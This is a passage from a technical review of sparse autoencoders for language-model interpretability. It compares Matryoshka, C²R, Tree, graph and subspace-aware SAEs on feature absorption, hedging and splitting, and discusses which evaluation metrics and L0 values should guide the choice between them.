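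The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs also depends on dictionary width. As the dictionary gets wider, they largely avoid the usual rise in absorption and their SCR scores generally improve, so they are most attractive at the widths where ordinary SAEs have the most trouble. At smaller widths, Karvonen and colleagues say the improvements may shrink or disappear. Group size may explain this. Bussmann and colleagues' standard first group is 1/32 of the dictionary, or 2,048 of 65,536 latents. With the same proportions, a dictionary of 4,096 latents would have a first group of only 128, which would make hedging much worse.

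Results on small language models give less support to the idea that Matryoshka SAEs escape the trade-off. On Pythia-160M, they had no advantage in spurious correlation removal (SCR). In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2 small, they did better than BatchTopK SAEs on concept families but not on first letters.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on a model trained only on chess, where the state of the board provides known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features and reconstructed the board about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above that. The researchers note that an L0 of 150 is high for this model, which has only 512 dimensions. Even so, the result suggests that the gains on Gemma do not carry over to every set of concepts.

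### Absorption exchanged for hedging

Nesting relies on small groups of latents learning general concepts cleanly, but small SAEs are especially prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* therefore argues that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. The first group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE has 2,048 latents, within the range of widths at which ordinary SAEs on Gemma hedged most.

The argument began in the comments under Nabeshima's post, where Chanin asked why the Matryoshka SAE in the toy model still mixed related features slightly, and whether the random choice of group sizes caused the mixing. Nabeshima retrained the SAE with every possible group size in every batch, and the mixing remained.

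Nabeshima attributed this to some of the nested reconstructions including the parent latent but not the child's. The missing child causes a large error in those reconstructions, which pulls the parent latent towards its children's features. When a child's latent is included, it has to cancel the parts of the other children's features that the parent latent adds. This would explain why sibling latents had small negative overlaps with each other's features.

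Chanin reproduced the effect with three features: a parent that occurred on 30% of inputs, and two children that each occurred on 40% of the parent's inputs, never together. The inner group had one latent, which learned the parent plus some of each child. An ordinary SAE with a single latent learned the same mixture, so the cause was the group's small size. Extending the earlier single-latent calculation to two children shows that reconstruction is best when each child's component is about 0.43 times the parent's, assuming the encoder and decoder share a direction and there are no constant offsets.

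Someone replied that this may not be an error. The inputs in this data form three clusters that point in similar directions, so a latent meaning "one of these three" would naturally include a bit of each child. Chanin answered that if an SAE can't recover the true features in a simple toy model where we know them, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Including a little of each child in a general latent may do no harm when detecting a concept, but when editing the model, it means that changing "starts with S" also changes the representation of particular words.

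In Bussmann and colleagues' blocked-influence experiment on Gemma, absorption fell at low L0, but loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR got worse. This is what we would expect if Matryoshka SAEs trade less absorption for more hedging, although the experiment did not measure hedging directly. *Feature Hedging* treats the same change as the extreme case, in which only the inner group's own error shapes its latents, and found that it produced clear hedging in a toy model. The paper's hedging measurements come from ordinary SAEs, so the amount of hedging in a Matryoshka SAE for a real language model remains an inference.

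### When the child is learned first

Chanin also pointed out that the nested loss prevents absorption only if the parent's latent comes before the child's, and that a strong enough child feature could come first.

Chanin's example has a parent with a strength of 2 that occurs on 30% of inputs, and a child with a strength of 10 that occurs on 15%. Leaving out a feature adds its probability times its squared strength to the expected error, which is 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 for the parent and 0.15 × 10² = 15 for the child. An inner group with one latent would therefore learn the child first. The parent is always present with the child, so this latent can reconstruct inputs containing the child exactly by including the parent's direction. The remaining error, 0.15 × 2² = 0.6, comes from inputs where the parent occurs without the child. A later latent can then represent the parent on only those inputs,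 which is absorption again.

Chanin thought this might never happen in a real language model. Nabeshima's reply was about feature mixing, not this case, and neither of them tested it on a real model. The example does show that nesting favours the features that reduce the error most, which are not necessarily the most general.

### Balancing the two errors

Because hedging and absorption push the parent latent's encoder row in opposite directions, *Feature Hedging* proposes using one to cancel the other, by giving each level of a Matryoshka SAE its own weight:

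L = Σ βₘ(‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ) + αL_aux

Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents, which is zero for BatchTopK. Setting every βₘ to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

The researchers first tried this on a parent feature that occurred on 25% of inputs and three child features that each occurred on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner group had one latent, and β was the weight on that group's error. With β at 0, the SAE showed absorption. When only the inner group's error trained the parent latent, the SAE showed hedging. At β = 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled and the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. Training started from the correct solution, so this shows that the balanced loss keeps the SAE close to that solution, but not that training would find it from a random start.

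The value of 0.25 depends on the data. When the three children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best β was about 0.17, and no single value suited all of them. The parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and had a slight gap for the rarest. A common child affects the inner group more because leaving it out causes more error. The researchers suggest that a separate weight for each latent might work better.

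They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B. The five levels had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was the next larger level's weight times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from smallest level to largest. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier, far more than most comparisons of SAE designs use.

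A multiplier of around 0.75 gave better results on TPP, splitting and sparse probing than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. One of the probing tests used parts of speech, which are general enough that the innermost levels should learn them. Absorption remained low at this setting. So modestly reducing the inner weights seems to keep most of the protection against absorption while improving other scores.

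SCR was the exception, improving as the multiplier rose. The researchers found this strange, since SCR and TPP should measure much the same thing. But Bussmann and colleagues saw something similar when they weighted each level by the number of latents it adds. With their five standard groups, this weighting would correspond to a multiplier of about 0.5. The weighting brought the model's prediction loss close to that of BatchTopK, but worsened both SCR and absorption. They concluded that equal weights were better, partly because the gap in prediction loss disappeared with longer training.

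The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a multiplier of 0.5 may be too low. Their innermost levels also differ in size, with 128 latents in *Feature Hedging* and 2,048 in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE. The smaller level should have more hedging and benefit more from a lower weight, so the best multiplier for an SAE with larger inner groups could be closer to 1.

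## Do other hierarchical or structured designs do better?

Several newer designs show much less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but none consistently beats Matryoshka SAEs. Most of the evidence comes from first-letter tasks and covers a narrow range of L0, so it is unclear whether absorption in these designs still rises as steeply as in ordinary SAEs when L0 falls.

### Making overlap expensive

Absorption makes the decoder columns of a parent latent and a child latent more similar. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, penalise such pairs during training. For each latent, they find the latent with the most similar decoder column and add to the loss

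ρ²(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two columns, or zero if that similarity is negative. The lists z₁ and z₂ contain the two latents' activations on every input in a training batch, and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations in a list z. Unlike an L1 penalty, which adds up activity input by input, this penalty also depends on how the activity is spread over the batch.

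The toy hierarchy in which the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5% shows the difference. Full absorption lowers the expected L1 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27. The sum of the two norms, divided by the square root of the batch size, goes the other way:

without absorption: √0.25 + √0.05 ≈ 0.72

with full absorption: √0.20 + √0.10 ≈ 0.76

The norms alone would not remove absorption. Jin and colleagues show that the norms discourage it only while the child latent's share of the parent direction, δ, is above a threshold. This threshold is a third in the toy hierarchy. In their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the median threshold across pairs was about 0.10, and 88.1% of the absorbing pairs had a δ above their own threshold.

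In the toy hierarchy, the clean columns are at right angles, so the weight ρ² makes the whole penalty zero without absorption, compared with about 0.38 with it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pushing similar columns apart, which an earlier design called OrtSAE does directly. Over five training runs at an L0 of 100, absorption averaged 0.066 with C²R, 0.082 with OrtSAE and 0.191 with BatchTopK. The 95% confidence intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap.

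Matryoshka SAEs had an average absorption score of only 0.036. Jin and colleagues tabulate results for six settings, which vary the language model, layer and training text. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption than C²R in five of them, although Jin and colleagues sometimes describe C²R as having the least. The exception is Qwen3-8B, where every design scores below 0.01 and there is little absorption left to reduce.

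C²R's advantage is that it keeps BatchTopK's reconstruction quality. On a score where 1 means the language model's output is unchanged, C²R gets 0.963, BatchTopK 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960. Doubling the weight of C²R's penalty lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043, but also lowered the reconstruction score from 0.963 to 0.952. The designs hardly differ in splitting, with 1.04 to 1.10 main latents per letter, or one to three extra latents across the whole alphabet.

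One control experiment gives another reason to distrust explanation scores. When Jin and colleagues removed the weight ρ², so that the penalty applied whether or not the columns were similar, the reconstruction score fell sharply to 0.844, but the explanation score rose from 0.924 to 0.987, the highest of any SAE in that comparison.

### Tying a child to its parent

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the architecture. Its latents are arranged in layers, and each has at most one parent, assigned from an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from using the first layer, the first two layers and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

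A child assigned to a parent that rarely fires will also rarely fire, so training periodically moves dead children to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors. In one test, this step reduced the share of dead latents in one layer from 8% to almost zero. The design still has more dead latents than competing designs, which the paper attributes to its rigid structure.

If "short" is an assigned child of "starts with S", it can't completely absorb its parent, because switching off the parent also switches off the child. The parent can still fire too weakly, however. The rule also covers only one parent per latent. "Short" is also an adjective, and if the tree assigns it to an adjective latent instead, it can still absorb "starts with S".

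The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had about as much absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs with the same sparsity in each layer, and much less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed better than both. With about 6,000 latents and an L0 of 8, they had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs, whose benefits tend to shrink in small dictionaries. With about 49,000 latents, the two had roughly equal absorption and splitting.

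A result that matches Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small is hard to interpret, because those SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs on the first-letter task in Dalili and Mahdavi's tests.

### Choosing latents one at a time

A matching-pursuit SAE builds its reconstruction by picking the latent that best matches the activation, subtracting that latent's contribution, and repeating on what is left. According to *Tree SAE*, this method recovered a hierarchy in toy data that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct.

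On GPT-2 small, however, *Tree SAE* found that matching-pursuit SAEs had significantly more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs tested, but their latents had lower explanation scores. The comparison is not at matched L0, because the number of latents these SAEs use varies by input, up to a maximum.

The selection rule may explain the absorption. Suppose the activation is p + c, and the dictionary has one latent for the parent p and another for p + c. If the dictionary columns have length 1, the parent latent matches the activation with a strength of 1 and the combined latent with a strength of about 1.41. The SAE selects the combined latent first, and because that latent accounts for the whole activation, the parent latent never fires.

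This also removes the protection that tied weights gave in the earlier toy model, even though matching-pursuit SAEs have tied weights. In an ordinary tied SAE, both latents would fire on p + c and together overshoot it, raising the error. Matching pursuit avoids the overshoot by subtracting after each step.

### Concepts with several parents

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that one parent per latent is too few. Their adaptive graph SAE lets each latent have no parents, one parent or several, and alternates between inferring these relations and retraining the dictionary. A set of latents qualifies as the parents of a child if it meets three conditions:

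- All of them usually fire when the child fires.
- Their combined contribution resembles the child's more closely than that of any smaller subset or any other candidate set of the same size.
- The child still improves the reconstruction when they are already active.

The inferred relations then guide a step that reverses absorption. If the child latent's column is c + δp, the SAE can move the parent's part back to the parent latent:

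f₂(c + δp) + f₁p = f₂c + (f₁ + δf₂)p

Here f₁ and f₂ are the activations of the parent and child latents. Both sides give the same reconstruction, but the parent latent fires more strongly on the right.

Shen and colleagues applied this step once to an already trained SAE. Absorption fell from 0.42 to 0.28, while variance explained and L0 barely changed. This is good evidence that an SAE can lose some of its absorption at a fixed L0 without reconstructing worse. The first condition may limit how much absorption the step can remove. If absorption stops a parent from firing on nearly all of a child's inputs, the two rarely fire together, and the method will not identify them as parent and child.

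The full method scored 0.092 for absorption on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 30,720 latents and an L0 of 50. Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.127 and BatchTopK 0.514. The full method explained 67% of the variance, one percentage point less than Matryoshka, and its explanation score was 0.864 against 0.810. Ablating the main latent for a letter also affected the model's answer about a fifth more than in an ordinary SAE, as expected if that latent missed fewer cases.

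The lead over Matryoshka SAEs is less certain than that over BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE had a rate of only 0.05 on the neighbouring layer, despite having twice as many latents and a lower L0. The two teams may have used different versions of the metric, but Shen and colleagues' Matryoshka baseline could also be weak.

Shen and colleagues also include a Tree SAE in their comparison, and it had the least absorption, at 0.051. They discount this result because the Tree SAE had a lower L0, 41, which they say makes its score look better. But a lower L0 usually increases absorption, so the difference more likely made the Tree SAE's score worse. The Tree SAE did have the lowest explanation score, 0.751, so choosing by that score would have ruled out the design with the least absorption.

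### Freezing the general latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the Matryoshka loss but adds a core of latents that take part in every nested reconstruction. To find the core, the researchers train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in the core and the smallest group affects the language model's next-token predictions. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect, freeze those latents' encoder rows, and retrain everything else from scratch.

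After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. The researchers then trained new SAEs with about 65,000 latents around this core, at target L0 values from 20 to 640. Their absorption was equal to or lower than that of standard Matryoshka SAEs, and they did better on RAVEL.

Two parts of the design should discourage absorption, though the paper does not test them separately. A frozen encoder row can't acquire the negative child component that absorption produces. The core latents are also exempt from the sparsity limit in the main experiments, so silencing one doesn't free a slot for another latent.

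Because of the exemption, these SAEs use more active latents than a standard Matryoshka SAE with the same target. Overall trends were similar in a control experiment that also applied the limit to the core, which suggests that the extra active latents are not the main reason for the improvement.

The explanation score drops sharply at the lowest L0 values, where it would normally be highest. The core latents can't fully explain this drop, because they make up 0.3% of the dictionary and a random sample of 1,000 latents would include about three of them, unless most of the others were dead. The other latents therefore seem to become less interpretable when very few latents can fire.

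### Concepts that don't form a tree

Hierarchy isn't the only reason for splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi consider concepts that need more than one direction, such as the months, which language models arrange in a ring. Suppose such a concept has d dimensions and strength t, and only k latents can fire for it at once. To reconstruct every case with an error of at most ε, an SAE needs at least

C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

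latents when k is less than d, where C doesn't depend on ε. When k reaches d, d latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

For a ring in two dimensions with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed error doubles the minimum number of latents. For a four-dimensional concept, the exponent is 3 if one latent can fire, 1 if two can, and 1/3 if three can. Allowing fewer latents to fire can therefore cause more splitting even when no concept is the parent of another.

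The subspace-aware SAE replaces individual latents with small groups, each covering several directions, and limits how many groups are active. A further penalty keeps each group from using more dimensions than it needs. In Mistral-7B, the selection method found 77 latents that responded to month names in an ordinary SAE, but only 8 groups in the subspace-aware SAE. One of these groups preserved the whole ring of months in calendar order. With matched budgets on GPT-2, the design had less absorption on concept families such as months and colours, but reconstructed activations less well.

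C²R could do harm here. Neighbouring months have similar directions because the concepts are related, not because one latent has absorbed another, but C²R penalizes similar columns in both cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

Tree-structured SAEs have trouble with concepts that usually but not always occur together. If a child can fire only with its parent but occurs with it just 95% of the time, then in the other 5% of cases the SAE must either leave the child out or fire the parent where it doesn't belong.

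The graph that Shen and colleagues' SAE learned suggests how limited trees are. About 65% of its latents had no parents or children. Of the latents with parents, 24% had more than one, which a tree does not allow. For example, a latent for appellants in lawsuits had three parents: latents for appeals courts, words such as "appeal", and the parties to a case. All three parents fired together on 91% of the tokens where the child fired, and the child fired on 99% of the tokens where all three parents did.

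That last figure also makes the child look like a composed latent, similar to "blue square", since it fires almost exactly where its three parents overlap. Shen and colleagues require a child to improve the reconstruction, and this one reduced the error by about 6% of the activation's squared size. The example shows that a latent can have several parents, but the boundary between a specialised concept and a combination of general ones isn't sharp.

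### A lower level or a flatter rise?

The table compares the designs. "Matched L0" refers to the comparison in that row.

| Design | Model and latents | L0 | Absorption and splitting | Main cost | Matched L0 | Matryoshka baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 60–120 | at L0 100, absorption 0.066 against Matryoshka's 0.036; 1.04 against 1.07 main latents per letter | none clear | yes | yes |
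| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small, 24,576 | 32–80 | both similar to Matryoshka | more dead latents | yes | yes |
| Adaptive graph SAE | Gemma 2 2B, 30,720 | 50 | absorption 0.092 against Matryoshka's 0.127 | one point of variance explained | yes | yes |
| Distilled Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, about 65,000 | 20–640 | absorption similar to Matryoshka or lower | low explanation scores at the lowest L0 | only in the control | yes |
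| Subspace-aware SAE | GPT-2 small, 24,576 | 60 and 120 | lower absorption on concept families | worse reconstruction | yes | yes |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | GPT-2 small, 24,576 | varies by input | both worse than TopK | low explanation scores | no | yes |

Absorption scores from different rows can't be compared directly. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.191 in Jin and colleagues' experiments and 0.514 in Shen and colleagues'. The two setups differed in L0, width, layer and training text.

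C²R and Tree SAEs both had less absorption than ordinary SAEs at every L0 tested. But each was tested over an L0 range of only a factor of two or two and a half, which is too narrow to show that absorption rises more slowly as L0 falls, given the variation between training runs. The distilled Matryoshka SAEs cover a much wider range, but their baseline already has little absorption at most settings. The main result for the adaptive graph SAE is at only one L0.

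The designs' mechanisms suggest that absorption will still rise in C²R as L0 falls, because its penalty is fixed while the benefit of freeing a slot grows. Absorption should rise more slowly in a Tree SAE, at least where the parent-child assignments are right, because the child can't fire without its parent and so absorption doesn't free a slot. A sweep down to a very low L0, with several runs at each setting, would test this.

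The subspace-aware SAE's result comes from tests on concept families, while the other results come from first-letter tests. Rankings can reverse between the two kinds of test, so a lower first-letter score for C²R or the adaptive graph SAE may not carry over to other concepts.

### Do the hierarchies correspond to real concepts?

An SAE can satisfy the rules of a hierarchy without learning a meaningful one. *Tree SAE* gives an example from one of its own SAEs. Latent 1343 fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", and two of its apparent children fire on narrower cases. A third, latent 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican". It qualifies as a child because latent 1343 also fires weakly on those words.

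A latent that fires very often causes similar errors. One latent in a Tree SAE fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but many unrelated latents almost never fired without it. The paper therefore counts a pair as valid only if the decoder columns of both parent and child also align with a probe trained to detect the child. On this test, Tree SAEs learned far more valid pairs than the other designs.

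Shen and colleagues' test gave a very different ranking. A language model judged whether pairs of latents formed a sensible relation between a broad concept and a specific one, without being told which design had produced them. It accepted 77% of the adaptive graph SAE's single-parent relations and only 23% of the Tree SAE's. Each paper's design scored best on that paper's own test, so neither result is strong evidence that one design's hierarchy is more meaningful.

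Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six designs without proposing a new one. They studied images rather than text, using SAEs with about 6,144 latents and an L0 of 64, trained on two image models and on Gemma 4's representations of image patches. For most designs, they inferred the hierarchy by linking two latents as parent and child if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred while the parent was active.

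Many of the links made sense. One SAE placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Other links reflected quirks of the image model, such as a "pool" latent that covered both swimming pools and billiards. Even an ordinary TopK SAE had a reasonable hierarchy covering about a third of its latents, though most hierarchies had only two levels.

An imposed hierarchy was less meaningful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposed an SAE in which each general latent has its own small set of children. Grandien and colleagues' version had 361 parents with 16 children each. The children fired consistently with their parents, as the architecture requires, but they were usually no more specific than the parents, and many had no clear interpretation. In matching-pursuit SAEs, by contrast, latents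 fired together so rarely that the method found no hierarchy on the two image models.

Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, where the parent latent still fires but tends to fire more weakly when the child fires strongly. This resembles the partial absorption in the earlier toy models. Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption. Soft absorption also persisted in the imposed hierarchy, because a rule that only requires the parent to be active can't stop it from firing weakly.

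The inferred hierarchies leave out the worst cases, because a parent latent that doesn't activate on its child's inputs isn't linked to that child. The measure of a latent's specificity also relies on similarity between images, not on human judgement. Because the study compares every SAE at the same L0, it can't show how hierarchies change with sparsity.

The deepest hierarchy came from a variant of the Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes. During training, it reconstructs each input with 64 active latents, then with 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. On one image model, its hierarchy covered more than half of its latents, compared with about a sixth for the standard Matryoshka design. The denser reconstructions may help because they let a parent and child fire together. Grandien and colleagues suggest that future designers may need to reconsider the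 sparsity constraint itself, since a denser SAE with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

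## Which metric should decide between SAEs?

The best metric is how well an SAE performs the user's intended task on data that wasn't used to choose the SAE. No general-purpose score is a safe substitute, because each can rank the worse of two SAEs higher, and the L0 and design that come out best depend on which score is used. If the user has labels for the concept of interest, a linear probe often does better than any SAE.

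### What each rule would choose

The table shows the choice each of six rules would lead to among SAEs like those in SAEBench, with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Rule | L0 it favours | Design it favours | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reconstruction at each L0 | none (reconstruction alone favours the highest) | BatchTopK below 100, little difference above | rejects a correct dictionary when L0 is too low |
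| Highest explanation score | the lowest | little difference | hardly notices missed cases |
| Least absorption | the highest | Matryoshka | ignores false positives |
| Best sparse probing | about 200 or more | Matryoshka below 200, ReLU above | rewards latents that track quirks of the test data |
| Lowest decoder cosine similarity | about 200 to 300 | can't compare designs | rewards random directions |
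| Best performance on the intended task | depends on the task | depends on the task | small or unrepresentative test sets |

Reconstruction is a reasonable first filter, since an SAE that reconstructs badly leaves out much of what the model represents. Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity–fidelity frontier necessary but not sufficient. They point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Choosing by the frontier alone would also have ruled out Matryoshka SAEs, which rank fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction below an L0 of 100 but lead on most of the other SAEBench metrics.

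Choosing by average explanation score leads to the sparsest SAE available. The average also counts every latent equally, although some matter far more than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures a latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on a token. Across more than 600 SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation.

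The paper then tested whether descriptions fit the dominant latents as well as they fit the others. A language model used a latent's description to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fired on them. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap was 5.9 points in BatchTopK SAEs and not significant in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Dominance also tended to rise as L0 fell, so a plain average may be most misleading for the sparse SAEs that get higher explanation scores.

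Sparse probing uses human labels, but a latent can score well without representing the labeled concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets. On the task of telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 82% of the time. The latent fires mainly on punctuation, and it did well because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A probe with many latents can also hide splitting, because it can combine the latents that a concept was split into.

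Decoder cosine similarity can be computed without labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it as one signal among several. It is useful for comparing SAEs of the same design at different L0 values, but not for comparing designs. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so a decoder made of random directions would score very well. A design that pushes decoder columns apart during training also automatically scores better.

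Choosing an SAE by its performance on the intended task can still go wrong if the evaluation dataset is too small. For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chose again with SAE probes included. An SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the separate test data. Some of those probes had probably scored best by chance, which would happen more often when choosing among hundreds of SAEs.

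### Why the least absorption isn't the best

Absorption metrics measure whether the main latents represent the concept on tokens that contain it, but not how those latents behave on other tokens. Under the ablation metric, a latent that fired on every token would have no absorption.

Suppose that 8% of tokens start with S. A narrow latent never fires wrongly but misses 32% of the S tokens because of absorption. A broad latent catches all the S tokens but also fires on 10% of the others:

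| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of S tokens absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Broad | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0% |

Minimising absorption would select the broad latent, although more than half of the tokens it fires on don't start with S.

Among SAEs of an ordinary design, this rule favors the one with the highest L0. At that L0, first-letter latents fire on many wrong tokens, and in toy models an L0 above the true value causes SAEs to mix features. The rule can also favor a narrow dictionary or one with many dead latents.

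Matryoshka SAEs have little absorption even at a moderate L0, so a user doesn't need such a dense SAE to keep absorption low. But their absorption scores on Gemma are close to zero at an L0 of both 80 and 160, so the metric can't help choose between those settings. It works better as a limit than as a target, with users rejecting SAEs that have too much absorption and ranking the rest by another metric.

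### Why not combine the scores?

Karvonen and colleagues argue that combining the SAEBench metrics into a single score would not be meaningful. Users have different priorities, and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports explanation and absorption scores for six ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. If we rank these SAEs by a weighted average of the explanation score and one minus the absorption score, the top SAE depends on the weights. The densest SAE, with an L0 of 1,924, ranks first when the explanation score's weight is below about 0.66, and the sparsest, with an L0 of 107, ranks first when the weight is higher. None of the four SAEs in between ranks first under any weights, so a user who wants a compromise can't use this average to choose one.

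Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design, with an L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing them with similar baselines. Many of the metrics correlate strongly with sparsity, so a new design can look better just because its SAEs are denser or sparser than the baseline's.

Matching L0 in this way shows whether a difference comes from the design. A user who only wants the best available SAE can instead compare each design at its own best L0. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for eight designs on sparse probing. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

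### A compromise L0 or a correct one?

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, which they put at about 200 to 250 for the same layer of the same model. If they are right, SAEs with an L0 of 50 to 150 are too sparse, and so are those in nearly all of the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons.

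The best compromise L0 depends on which scores it balances. Explanation scores are better at a low L0, partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the latents, so giving them less weight would raise the compromise L0. But the estimate of 200 to 250 is also uncertain, and single first-letter latents work best at a much lower L0.

Neither position has enough support to be the default for every use. Sweeping L0 up to 300 or 400 would cover both recommendations, so the choice between them could be based on the task.

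Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on a toy model with a true L0 of 11 and found that a wide range of sparsity penalties all produced an L0 close to 11. If the same happened in a language model, an L0 that hardly changed over a range of penalties might be another clue to a good value. So far they have shown this only in the toy model.

### Is there one right dictionary?

There can be a correct L0 only if there is a correct set of features to find. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken into smaller parts. They tested for this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

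Some of the transferred latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they captured information it had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. Other latents made reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar latents from the smaller SAE, so these latents mostly repeated what it already represented. Larger SAEs were therefore more complete, but many of their latents were combinations, like the one for "Einstein".

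Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, and advise users to try several and keep the one that suits their task. They acknowledge that their methods can't identify that width in advance.

On this view, splitting is a choice about detail. Absorption is still a flaw, because hardly anyone wants a latent for words that start with S except "short". Karvonen and colleagues call such latents "gerrymandered" because the exceptions are arbitrary. Even "dogs other than labradors" would be a usable category if its label mentioned the exception. A metric can therefore penalise gaps that an SAE's users don't know about without rewarding either finer or coarser divisions of concepts.

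Peng and colleagues dispute the claim that there is no fixed set of features to find. Their theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the most common features that smaller ones find. In the embedding models they studied, about 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a dataset.

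Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, but all had an L0 of about 35 to 44. The theory also suggests that this tight sparsity, rather than width alone, could have produced many of the combined latents.

However, matching latents between SAEs by decoder direction is of little use for detecting absorption, because absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when and how strongly they fired, and about 60% persisted in one model and 66% in the other. A match required a correlation of at least 0.7. If we treat latents as either on or off, a rare latent that lost half its cases and gained no new ones would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the original. A dictionary can therefore look stable on this test even if its latents no longer fire in many of the cases they should.

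### What is the SAE for?

A monitor for a known behaviour, such as deception, needs high recall. Absorption is especially harmful here because the misses are systematic. If a latent missed 30% of cases at random, it would miss three instances in a row only 2.7% of the time, but one that never fires on a particular form of the behaviour will miss that form however often it occurs.

Exploration can tolerate more absorption. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that most of the negative results come from tasks where the concept is known in advance. In one of their examples, researchers want to find out what makes people engage with news headlines. They train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, select latents that predict engagement, and have a language model describe each one. They can then label every headline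 using the description instead of the latent, so headlines the latent missed still get the right label.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a topic appears in 5% of headlines, and its latent misses 30% of those for reasons unrelated to engagement. The researchers compare the headlines on which the latent fires with all the others. The missed headlines make up only about 1.6% of that second group, so the comparison still recovers about 98% of the topic's true effect. The estimate is about 20% noisier because the latent fires on fewer headlines.

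But relabelling headlines can only correct a latent that the search has selected. Splitting may do more harm than absorption because it can make the search miss a concept. If ten latents each cover a tenth of the topic, each estimate is about three times as noisy, and none may stand out.

Sometimes the researcher needs the finer detail. In another example from the position paper by Peng and colleagues, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would not have shown this.

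Circuit analysis traces which latents lead to an output, and it is harder when one concept needs many latents. With absorption, the analysis attributes "starts with S" to a different latent for some words, so one mechanism can look like several. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related problem called sharding, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts.

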